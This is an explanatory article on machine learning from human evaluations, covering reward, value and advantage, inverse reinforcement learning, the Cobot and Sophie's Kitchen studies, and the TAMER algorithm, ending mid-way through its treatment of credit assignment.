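# Learning from human evaluations without modelling the teacher's own policy

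## What it means to learn from evaluations and not from the teacher's own behaviour

In learning from human evaluations, a person (the teacher) trains a machine learning system (the learner) by judging what it does. The teacher watches the learner and responds with a button press, a rating, a choice between two attempts or a few words. The teacher does not perform the task or write a program to score it. Researchers trained a chat-room agent this way around 2000, then robots and game-playing programs, and more recently language models. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has become the predominant method for aligning large language models (getting them to behave as people want).

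Learning from evaluations is attractive because people can often tell good work from bad without being able to do the work themselves. But a button press comes with no explanation of what it means, so the learner's designer has to build in assumptions about how teachers evaluate, which can be wrong.

### Reward, value and advantage

Most of these methods use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in that field describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, a transition function Pr(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that bears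 on the future, so that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

The learner's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the total it should maximise, the discounted return, as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward for the coming step, R₂ the reward for the step after, and so on. If γ is 0, only the first term survives, and Sutton and Barto call such a learner "myopic". As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones.

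A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V^π(s) is the return a learner can expect if it starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever π recommends, and follows π from then on. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, write the action value as

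Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. The advantage is the difference between the two, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). It measures how much better an action is than what the learner's current policy achieves on average in that state.

Suppose a robot in a corridor earns a reward of 1 for each empty can it collects. If it turns to the desk beside it, it picks up 2 cans and the task ends. If it heads for the kitchen, it earns nothing on that step, but on the next step it picks up 10 cans and the task ends. With γ = 0.9, the action value is 2 for the desk and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the kitchen. If the robot chooses between them with equal probability, the state value in the corridor is 5.5, so the advantage of the kitchen is 9 − 5.5 = 3.5.

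| In the corridor | γ = 0.9, coin toss | γ = 0.9, kitchen 90% of the time | γ = 0, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for setting off to the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, kitchen | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Q, desk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| V | 5.5 | 8.3 | 1 |
| Advantage, kitchen | 3.5 | 0.7 | −1 |

The immediate reward for the better action is zero throughout. The advantage of the kitchen shrinks from 3.5 to 0.7 as the robot goes there more often, although the action has become no worse. A myopic robot prefers the desk, as would any robot with a discount factor below 0.2.

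### Demonstrations, evaluations and advice

A person who wants this robot to go to the kitchen can help in several ways. Driving it there by remote control is a demonstration. Telling it to check the kitchen first is advice. Pressing a button to approve after the robot sets off for the kitchen on its own is an evaluation.

Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Najar and Chetouani define advice as any teaching signal that a teacher can send without carrying out the task, which includes evaluations. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, use the word more narrowly, to mean suggesting an action when a certain condition holds. It is more useful to define advice as a message about what to do or what matters, and evaluation as a judgement of what the learner did. Some messages combine the two. A teacher who responds to a wrong turn with "no, left"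 has evaluated the last action and named a better one, which Najar and Chetouani call corrective feedback.

Demonstrations and evaluations also carry different information. A demonstration contains an action for every state it passes through, while an approval covers only the action the robot took, and a disapproval doesn't specify what the robot should have done instead. Evaluations also differ in what they target. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists feedback on a particular action, on a mistaken guess about the person's goal, on a general preference and on the limits of acceptable help, and warns against treating these as interchangeable.

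### Why inferring goals from behaviour needs a model of the person

The two main ways to use demonstrations both centre on the teacher's own policy. In behavioural cloning, the learner estimates that policy from recorded pairs of states and actions, and copies it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner tries to work out what the teacher was trying to achieve. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task where IRL should help, since it is hard to write down how drivers trade off the things they care about. They modelled the expert as trying to maximise an unknown weighted sum of known features.

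The word "optimal" matters a great deal in this definition, because an IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person with given goals would act, to infer goals from actions. In the corridor example, suppose an observer who does not know how much the person values whatever is in the kitchen sees the person drive the robot to the desk. If the observer assumes that the person acts optimally with a discount factor of 0.9, the kitchen can be worth at most 2 / 0.9, or about 2.2 cans. But if the person is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.1, the same choice is consistent with a kitchen worth up to 20 cans. And if the person could not steer the robot through the kitchen door, the observer can learn nothing from the choice about the kitchen's value.

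Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two problems with inferring rewards from behaviour. First, several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, even when the model of how preferences produce behaviour is correct. Second, that model is never quite right, because a complete one would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. For instance, most IRL algorithms assume that people discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk, but behavioural evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk.

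In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Learning the model from data is also difficult. They cite impossibility results by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for algorithms that must learn both a person's goals and the person's way of pursuing them from a single stream of behaviour. People also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier attempts to allow for uncertain or suboptimal people, all of which assumed that the person's policy was fixed over time.

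### Judging without being able to do

Teachers do not appear to need to be able to perform a task to evaluate a learner's attempts at it. Knox and Stone require only that the person can observe the learner's behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal that a program can turn into a number. Most people cannot fly a simulated helicopter, for example, so they cannot demonstrate how, but Knox and Stone argue that anyone who can judge the overall quality of the flying should be able to train a learner to fly. They add that evaluation can also succeed where advice fails, since a teacher may know that something went badly without knowing why. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the teacher to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete's performance but whose comments still help.

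The helicopter example is an argument, not an experiment that Knox and Stone ran. Better evidence comes from a 2018 study by Garrett Warnell and colleagues on the Atari game Bowling. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out that the trained programs outscored the people who had trained them. This is good evidence that the teacher's skill at a task does not limit the learner's, but it does not show that the teacher's skill at judging is irrelevant, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their later survey.

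The helicopter argument also has a gap, because a teacher who doesn't need to be able to fly may still need some of a pilot's foresight. Knox and Stone's method treats each signal as a label on the last action or short run of actions, and it relies on the teacher to have considered the long-term effects. A pilot might know whether a particular push on the stick two seconds ago was a good one, but a bystander might not. The overall quality of a flight is easier to judge, at least when the flight ends in a crash. Comparing whole stretches of behaviour requires less foresight from the teacher, but the learner then has to work out which action made the difference.

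### How far the signal is independent of the task

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a programmed function of the task, such as the score in a game. This is environmental reward, and a person's evaluation recorded as a number is human reward. Knox and Stone remove environmental reward entirely, leaving a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function R, which they write as MDP\R. The teacher alone then decides what counts as good behaviour, and can change the goal partway through.

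A teacher who only evaluates behaviour can use the same reward buttons for any task. Knox, Stone and Breazeal showed this in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* with a wheeled robot called Nexi and a presentation remote, on which one button gave +1 and another −1. Every couple of seconds the robot turned left, turned right, moved forward or stayed still, depending on where a movable object was in relation to it. Knox taught it five behaviours, including approaching the object, stopping at conversational distance from it and turning its back on it. He used the same algorithm for all five and changed only which actions he rewarded and how he moved the object. The first behaviour took 27.3 minutes of active training, and the other four took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes each. Knox was the only trainer and had designed the system, so the experiment shows that such training is possible but provides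 little evidence of how well an ordinary user would do.

Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because what Knox saw differed from the robot's data. Most often the object had moved out of range of the motion-capture cameras, so the robot was acting on the object's old position while Knox judged its actions by the real one. There was also a delay between the robot starting an action and visibly moving, so a button press could be applied to the wrong action. The team added an alarm for the first problem and adjusted the length of the actions for the second. Knox then taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions, though by then he had also had another half day of practice and had found what seemed to be a better training strategy.

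The teacher's signal does not depend on the task's programmed reward, but it depends heavily on the teacher seeing and understanding what happened. Its usefulness also depends on the learner's inputs. The robot Nexi received only the object's distance and angle, so button presses could not have taught it to approach red objects and avoid blue ones.

### A model of evaluating in place of a model of acting

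A learner can learn from evaluations without a model of the teacher's policy, which is how the teacher would act in the task. It still needs some assumption about how the teacher evaluates, because otherwise it has no way to interpret a +1. Confusing the teacher's policy with how the teacher evaluates can lead to the mistaken conclusion that the learner needs no model of the teacher at all.

Suppose the can-collecting robot sets off for the kitchen and the teacher presses +1. If the press is an MDP reward, it is wrong, because that step earns nothing. If it expresses an action value, it makes sense, because the kitchen is worth 9 and the desk 2. If it expresses an advantage, it also makes sense, but the teacher's feedback should weaken as the robot's behaviour improves, from 3.5 to 0.7 in the table, and a learner could mistake this for a drop in the action's value. The press may also mean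 only that the teacher thinks the robot chose correctly, without indicating how much better the choice was. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward as the central theoretical contribution of this line of work.

Specialists do not always agree on how a method interprets feedback. In TAMER, the learner predicts the teacher's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. Zhang and colleagues classified it under reward in their 2019 survey and under value in their 2021 one. The distinction makes little difference for TAMER because its learner is myopic, and at γ = 0 the formula for Q reduces to R. It matters a good deal for other methods. Both surveys cite work by James MacGlashan and colleagues with simulated teachers, where an algorithm's ability to settle on a good policy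 depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning the algorithm assumed.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the fullest account of what a model of evaluating involves. It treats every signal from a person as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to some behaviour of the robot. The probability that the person chooses option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the corresponding behaviour and β measures how rational the person is. If a person chooses between two recorded attempts with rewards of 2 and 1, they pick the better one 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and more than 99% when β = 5.

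The options behind a +1 or a −1 are less obvious. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations, so they let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the person expected it to do. On this model, a teacher who expected little can approve of the same behaviour that a teacher who expected a lot would disapprove of, so the learner needs some idea of the teacher's expectation before it can use the signal.

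Demonstrations fit the same formula, so the contrast with IRL may not be real, and the literature is divided on this. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers generally formulate learning from preferences as an IRL problem, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that RLHF is not an inverse problem in the IRL sense, because its goal is not to rationalise observed behaviour. Each position is partly right. With both demonstrations and preferences, the learner infers a hidden reward from a person's choices, but the person chooses from different options. A demonstrator is assumed to have chosen the best of all the trajectories they could have produced, which is unrealistic for a novice flying a helicopter. The same novice could probably pick the better of two recordings, which is what a judge is assumed to have done. Learning from evaluations therefore still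 requires a model of the teacher, but one that assumes an ability people are more likely to have. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this approach, adopting the framework of Jeon and colleagues for its models of human feedback.

Methods that learn from evaluations depend on what they assume about how the teacher evaluates. They commonly assume that the teacher is competent, meaning that they can recognise a good action even if it pays off only later, and that the teacher is consistent. Researchers often express consistency as the probability C that a right-or-wrong label agrees with the truly best action, where 1 describes a flawless teacher and 0.5 one whose labels are uninformative. Random errors average out over enough labels, but systematic errors do not. Many methods also assume that the teacher judges each action regardless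 of how the learner usually behaves. Knox and Stone themselves doubted this last assumption. They conjectured, but had not tested, that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves.

When the teacher uses words, the designer must also assume that the learner knows what they mean, and a literal reading is not always enough. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would literally obey this instruction, but a person who wanted that would have told the robot to stay still.

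These are empirical claims about people, and researchers have tested them less often than one might expect. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Calarina Muslimani and Matthew Taylor of algorithms for learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half of them had been validated with human participants other than the researchers. Researchers usually substitute a simulated teacher, a program that computes ratings from the environmental reward in whatever way its designer chose. In the 2026 study, human raters frequently gave different ratings to attempts that had earned nearly the same environmental reward.

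## Up to 2006: approval and disapproval treated as ordinary reward

Some of the early work on rewarding machines by hand borrowed from dog training. In clicker training, the trainer first gets the animal to associate a click with food, then clicks at the moment it does something the trainer wants repeated, building complicated tricks from simple movements. Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, adapted the method to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, and argued that it was a promising way to teach a pet robot unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. In the same year, Bruce Blumberg and colleagues used clicker training to teach an animated dog.

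Other researchers let people give rewards and punishments whenever they liked, and fed the resulting number into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm treated a person's +1 as the reward R(s, a) in a Markov decision process, just like a point scored in a game. This let researchers use existing algorithms unchanged. But Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that this approach assumes people will give feedback in the way the algorithm expects. The best early evidence on whether they do comes from studies in a chat room and a simulated kitchen.

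### Cobot in the chat room

LambdaMOO is a text-only virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users wander through the rooms of a mansion, talk, and type verbs such as "comfort" or "hug" to act on one another. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. At first it only responded to others. It counted who did what to whom, and would tell users who their most frequent companions were or who behaved most like them. These statistics were popular. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, counted about three interactions with Cobot per thousand events before it offered them and more than fifty afterwards.

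In May 2000 Cobot began to act on its own initiative, an experiment that Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describe in detail. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions:

- stay silent (one action);
- raise sport or politics as a topic, either by proposing it or by repeating a sentence from the *Boston Globe* (four actions);
- start a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in (two actions);
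- comment on the mood of the room (one action);
- introduce two people it had not seen interact (one action).

Anyone in the room could respond with the verbs "reward" and "punish", which Isbell and colleagues had added. They also let Cobot learn from verbs that people already used on it playfully, such as "hug" and "spank", but gave these less weight. Cobot applied all feedback to whichever of its nine actions it had taken most recently, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. This was a crude solution to credit assignment, the problem of deciding which past action a piece of feedback refers to. Cobot still answered questions and chatted, so a user who hugged it for a good answer unwittingly rewarded whatever it had last done unprompted. Isbell and colleagues accepted this as noise.

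Cobot learned a separate value function from each user's feedback, rather than one from everybody's, and acted on a mixture of the policies learned for whoever was present. Its developers expected a few people to do far more training than the rest, and this arrangement limited how much any one person could influence Cobot. It also kept each learning problem small. A single learner would have needed inputs for the presence or absence of about 250 people, and would have had fewer than 700 examples a month from which to learn that it mattered who was in the room.

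Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. An event here is an action that drew any feedback, so people responded to about one action in twenty. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 or fewer events and 15 gave 50 or more. The most active, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave 594. Another user followed Cobot to its home room, where it was generally alone, and trained it there.

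For most people, Cobot's policy ended up close to random, as would be expected from so little feedback. It learned a good deal from the most dedicated trainers. User M consistently rewarded roll calls, and Cobot's policy for User M chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and the policy for User S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random among nine actions. When either of them entered the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what they liked, then shifted back when they left. Some preferences depended on the circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls most when there had already been several, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one.

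### Why Cobot's average reward fell

Cobot's average reward, however, fell as it learned. Researchers normally judge a reinforcement learning system by whether this average rises, but Isbell and colleagues concluded that the measure was at fault, for two reasons.

First, the tastes of LambdaMOO's users changed over time. They prized novelty, and something they found delightful in May could annoy them by August. A reward function in a Markov decision process is fixed, so a learner that assumes one can't account for these changes. Second, once Cobot was behaving as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake.

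A made-up example shows how the second effect can mislead. Suppose that early on, 60 of every 100 actions please a user, who gives +1 to half of those and −1 to half of the others. The total is 30 − 20 = 10, or 0.1 per action. Later, 90 of every 100 actions please the user, who now responds to only one in twenty of each kind. The total is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, or 0.04 per action. Cobot's average reward has fallen by more than half, even though its actions please the user much more often.

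The evidence that this happened comes mainly from Users M and S, who gave feedback less often as the experiment went on even though Cobot had learned to do what they liked. This is suggestive, but they are only two people, and they too may simply have grown tired of the game. Satisfaction with a well-trained Cobot cannot explain the silence of most of the other users, because Cobot had barely learned anything about them. A likelier explanation is that people quickly lose interest in training something if they cannot see that it has any effect, which Isbell and colleagues had anticipated when designing the system. They concede that drifting tastes are difficult to quantify in such an environment.

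Cobot could not have distinguished contentment, boredom and discouragement, since none of them produces a signal. A programmed reward function avoids this ambiguity because it returns a number at every step.

### Sophie's Kitchen

Cobot's users trained it to suit their own tastes, so there was no independent standard for judging how well they had taught it. Thomaz and colleagues studied teachers who all had the same definite task. In their computer game, *Sophie's Kitchen*, a simulated robot called Sophie has to bake a cake. It must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. The game has on the order of 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each.

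Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the action value Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that Sophie has reached, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The learning rate α, which sets how far each new experience moves the estimate, was 0.3, and the discount factor γ was 0.75. The game itself gave a little reward, including −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. The rest came from the teacher, who could drag the mouse up or down at any moment to send a reward between −1 and 1.

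Suppose all the estimates start at zero, and the teacher sends +1 when Sophie tips the flour into the bowl. The value of that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie carries the flour to the table, the value of carrying it rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, without any further reward from the teacher. Credit spreads backwards from the approved action slowly in this way. One workable recipe takes 28 steps, and with γ = 0.75 a reward of 1 for the finished cake would be worth only about 0.0004 at the first step. Sophie therefore depended heavily on what the teacher did along the way.

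Eighteen people took part. They rated their own experience with machine learning at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a wide spread. They trained Sophie for as long as they felt necessary. The experimenter then tested how much of the baking Sophie could do alone and paid them between $5 and $10 according to the result. All but one succeeded in teaching the task. A software error interrupted four of the sessions, so some of the analyses cover only 13 people.

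#### Rewards for things that had not happened yet

The instructions said that participants could not tell Sophie what to do and could only send feedback. They also said that clicking on an object before sending a message would tell Sophie that the message was about that object. In fact, the algorithm ignored which object a participant had clicked on. Thomaz and colleagues included this option only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

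Many of the participants were trying to communicate what Sophie should do next. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of their object-specific rewards concerned the object that Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at positive rewards for the empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf in front of Sophie, because these rewards could hardly be feedback. Leaving an empty bowl on the shelf is not a step in baking a cake, so a person who rewards it presumably wants Sophie to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such a reward at least once.

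These anticipatory rewards impair Q-learning. Suppose Sophie has just put the flour back on the shelf unused, and the teacher, hoping Sophie will take the bowl next, clicks on the bowl and sends +1. The algorithm credits the last action, so the value of putting the flour back rises by 0.3. Researchers had long studied delayed rewards, and Q-learning can pass those back to earlier actions, but it cannot pass a reward forward to an action Sophie has not yet taken.

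It is harder to say how common this is outside Sophie's Kitchen. Some participants told the experimenters that they had not understood what the object-specific rewards meant, so they may have made a few of the clicks on empty bowls just to see what would happen. Being able to click on an object may also have encouraged people to point at things, which they could not have done with a two-button remote like the one Knox used with the robot Nexi. Still, the participants gave guidance after being told that they could not, and several said in interviews that they had meant to do so.

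#### Seven rewards in ten were positive

On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more positive rewards than negative ones in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the explanation Thomaz and colleagues first suspected, that Sophie had improved and so deserved more praise.

They offer two explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a pupil in need of encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped punishing it because punishment seemed to do nothing. A Q-learner lowers its estimate when it receives a negative reward, but it does not visibly react, and the effect on its behaviour appears only when it next faces the same choice. A person watching the screen could feel ignored. The study cannot distinguish between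 these explanations, and both may be true.

In either case, the zero point of the scale is wrong. If every message had been at full strength, 69.8% positive and 30.2% negative messages would average about +0.4, even if the agent did little right. For an algorithm that maximizes total reward, this counts as success, and later researchers found that it can lead a learner to go round in circles collecting praise.

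### Why one group of teachers went quiet and the other did not

Participants in Thomaz and colleagues' study gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, by which time many people were rewarding or punishing nearly every action. Given what had happened with Cobot, the researchers had expected feedback to decline over the session.

Thomaz and colleagues attribute this to the teachers' changing picture of the learner. A Q-learner explores more or less at random for a while, then seems to improve suddenly when it starts again after a failure. Several participants described Sophie as learning in stages like this. They reported realising at some point that their feedback was helping even when it had no immediate effect, and they then gave more of it. Unfortunately, this meant that the teachers gave most of their feedback late, whereas a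 Q-learner benefits more from early rewards. The use of object-specific rewards fell over time, because many people tried them early on, noticed correctly that clicking on an object made no difference, and stopped.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the teachers were in very different situations.

| | Cobot | Sophie's Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 254 users sharing one agent | 18 participants, one at a time |
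| Duration | Five months | One session, ended by the participant |
| What the teacher stood to gain | More agreeable company | $5 to $10, depending on the agent's test |
| Pace of actions | One every few minutes | Continuous, with a short pause for feedback |
| Amount of feedback | About 1 action in 20 | 0.77 rewards per action |
| Trend | Falling | Rising over the first three quarters |

Sophie's teachers had money at stake and a learner that responded within minutes, while most of Cobot's users had neither. Both studies, and what happened to the object-specific rewards, are consistent with the idea that people gave feedback for as long as it seemed to achieve something they still wanted.

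Sophie's teachers could also end the session when they were satisfied, which is a simpler reason why they did not appear to fall silent. Once a participant told the experimenter that the training was finished, no more actions were recorded. LambdaMOO users who were happy with Cobot, by contrast, stayed in the room without rewarding it, and each unrewarded action went into the average. Thomaz and colleagues would have had to keep people teaching long after Sophie could bake a cake to find out whether their feedback faded too. Another possibility, which researchers did not develop until 2017, is that people's rewards express an advantage, which shrinks as the learner improves.

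A Q-learner handles fading feedback badly, whatever the cause, because it counts silence as a reward of zero. Suppose a teacher rewards an action until its estimated value is 1, then stops because the lesson seems complete. If no later reward supports the estimate, it falls to 0.7 after one repetition without feedback and 0.49 after two, so the algorithm gradually unlearns an action the teacher was satisfied with.

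### Giving teachers more ways to communicate

The assumptions that failed were about what a reward refers to and how steadily people supply it, not about the teachers' competence. Seventeen of the 18 got their cake baked, and a LambdaMOO user is the best authority on what that user finds amusing. An ordinary reward function judges what has just happened by a fixed standard, and returns zero only when the event is worth zero. Sophie's teachers also used rewards to guide and apparently to encourage her, and they changed their habits as they formed a view of how she learned. Cobot's users apparently changed their minds about what they liked, and it was unclear what their silence meant.

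Thomaz and colleagues responded by separating the messages that people had been combining in one number. In the next version of the game, the left mouse button still sent feedback, but a right click on an object meant "pay attention to this". If a teacher sent this message before Sophie acted, the algorithm tried to choose an action involving that object. The researchers also planned a separate signal for encouraging Sophie without rewarding any particular action.

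To make punishment look less futile, they added an undo response. After negative feedback, Sophie would reverse its last action where it could, for instance by putting down what it had just picked up. The teacher sees at once that the feedback has registered, and Sophie returns to where it was before the mistake and can choose again. Some actions can't be reversed, such as mixing an egg into batter.

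A third change was meant to help teachers understand what Sophie was about to do. Before acting, Sophie now looked back and forth between the objects it was considering, and did so for longer when more actions seemed equally good.

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, tested these ideas in follow-up studies with 200 people. An expert following a strict protocol trained 20 agents with and without guidance, to estimate the most that guidance could achieve. Non-experts then played the game with and without guidance. Guidance improved learning for both the expert and the non-experts, on measures that included the number of failed attempts. The looking behaviour led people to give less guidance when Sophie had few actions to choose between and more when it had many, which is when guidance is most useful. Treating negative feedback differently from positive feedback, as the undo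 response does, made learning more efficient and more robust.

A right click on the bowl is advice rather than an evaluation, so part of the improvement from guidance must come from the extra information the teacher can now supply. The rest may come from cleaner evaluations, since a teacher with a proper way to point at the bowl has less reason to reward it in advance. The comparison does not show how much each contributed.

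The new version by Thomaz and colleagues considerably improved communication between teacher and learner, but it still treated evaluations as rewards in the technical sense. When a teacher sent +1 with the left button, Q-learning added it to the other rewards received over time and passed it back to earlier actions.

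## 2008 to 2009: predicting the teacher's approval and acting on the prediction

Q-learning passes rewards back to earlier actions because, in many tasks, a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that a person's approval does not need to be passed back in this way. A teacher who approves of an action has presumably considered where it will lead, so the learner can treat the approval as a judgement of what it has just done. Their method, Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement (TAMER), learns to predict the teacher's approval and takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

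TAMER does not use any reward programmed into the task. It assumes that the teacher's rewards follow a function H(s, a), which gives the reward for action a in state s, and it learns an approximation, Ĥ(s, a). It does this by supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples. Each action the learner takes is an example, and the teacher's button presses are its label. Ĥ is therefore a reward model, a learned function that predicts the teacher's evaluations. If Ĥ is accurate, the learner can carry on after the teacher has left. Cobot and Sophie had no reward model, and their algorithms treated each human reward as if it came from the task.

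### The algorithm

In its simplest form, TAMER is for tasks slow enough that a press clearly refers to the last action. The learner repeats four steps:

1. Add up the teacher's presses since the previous time step to get a number, h.
2. If h is not zero, compare it with the prediction for the last action, and adjust the model to bring the prediction closer to h.
3. Observe the current state and compute Ĥ(s, a) for every available action.
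4. Take the action with the highest prediction, then wait for the next time step.

Knox and Stone used a linear model, which describes each state and action by a list of numbers f (the features) and predicts human reward as a weighted sum of them, w · f. The adjustment in step 2 is

w ← w + α (h − w · f) f

where α is a small step size.

The learner skips step 2 when h is zero because silence is ambiguous. Knox and Stone explain that the teacher may not be paying attention, or may have stopped training because they are satisfied. A TAMER learner therefore keeps its predictions when the teacher falls silent, whereas Sophie's Q-learning algorithm would gradually unlearn what it had been taught. This removes one cause of forgetting, but a teacher who keeps responding and becomes harder to please will still lower the learner's predictions. Researchers took up that problem in 2017.

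In code, TAMER differs only slightly from reinforcement learning. On the website for their 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The main changes are to set the discount factor γ to 0, replace the environmental reward with h, make no update when h is zero, and always choose the action with the highest estimate.

### Why approval needs no long-range credit assignment

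In checkers, the programmed reward is typically zero until the game ends, so a reinforcement learner must work out which of its many moves led to the result. A person watching can object to a bad move immediately, even if it loses no pieces, because they know it will cause trouble later. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) conjectured that human reward reflects an action's long-term value. If so, the learner does not need to add up future rewards, and the discount factor γ can be 0. At the time, little more than TAMER's success at Tetris supported this conjecture.

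A teacher who presses +1 as the can-collecting robot sets off for the kitchen has already judged where that action will lead, which Q-learning would otherwise have to learn. TAMER therefore needs the teacher, rather than the algorithm, to have foresight. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues compare human reward to a noisy sample of the return the teacher expects from an action, and acknowledge that the teacher's understanding of the task may be flawed. If the teacher does not know about the cans in the kitchen and rewards the robot for turning to the desk, a TAMER learner will keep turning to the desk, because it has no other information about which actions are worthwhile. The teacher also has to show which action is right in each kind of situation, and can't just reward the robot for arriving somewhere. Knox and Stone tested in 2012 whether a less myopic learner would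 do better.

### Only the ranking has to be right

The learner uses its predictions only to choose among the actions available in its current state. It will therefore behave just as it would with a perfect model of the teacher if

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂).

Suppose a teacher would give +1 for heading to the kitchen and −1 for turning to the desk. With a step size of 0.01 and a separate feature for each action, the robot predicts 0.01 and −0.01 after one rating of each. Both predictions are far from the true values, but the robot already chooses the kitchen. In Q-learning, the size of the values also matters, because the algorithm uses the value of one action to compute the values of earlier ones.

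This also makes TAMER less vulnerable to teachers who are generous with praise. If a teacher adds 0.4 to every evaluation, the ranking of actions stays the same. But the learner can only rank actions properly once it has some evidence about them, and TAMER normally does not explore deliberately. Knox and Stone rely on the teacher to punish an unwanted action until its prediction falls below that of an alternative, which the learner then tries. If an encouraging teacher instead gives a mediocre action +0.3 while a better, untried action still has a prediction of 0, the learner will keep choosing the mediocre one.

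Most of the rewards that Sophie's teachers gave were positive, so this is a realistic worry. In the instructions for their Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone suggested that if the learner was not doing something the teacher wanted, the teacher could punish more and praise less until the desired action appeared, then reward it heavily. This doesn't help if the teacher doesn't know about the better action or its value, and Knox and Stone accept that the learner then needs some other way to explore.

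The 2009 design paper also explains why TAMER predicts approval of actions rather than states. Knox and colleagues tried a model of states alone, H(s), and the agent learned nothing appreciable. For that model to work, the teacher's feedback would have to rank all states correctly. With H(s, a), the best action only has to rank highest in each state.

### Working out which action the teacher meant

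In a task with several time steps per second, the learner has already taken further actions by the time a teacher can judge one and press a button. Cobot's developers had credited all feedback to the latest of its nine actions, which was reasonable when those came minutes apart. For faster tasks, Knox and Stone divide the credit among recent actions according to how long people take to react.

They assume that each press refers to one past time step, but that the learner does not know which. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, the credit for a step is the probability that the teacher was responding to it:

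credit = ∫ f(x) dx

where x runs from the time between the end of the step and the press to the time between its start and the press.

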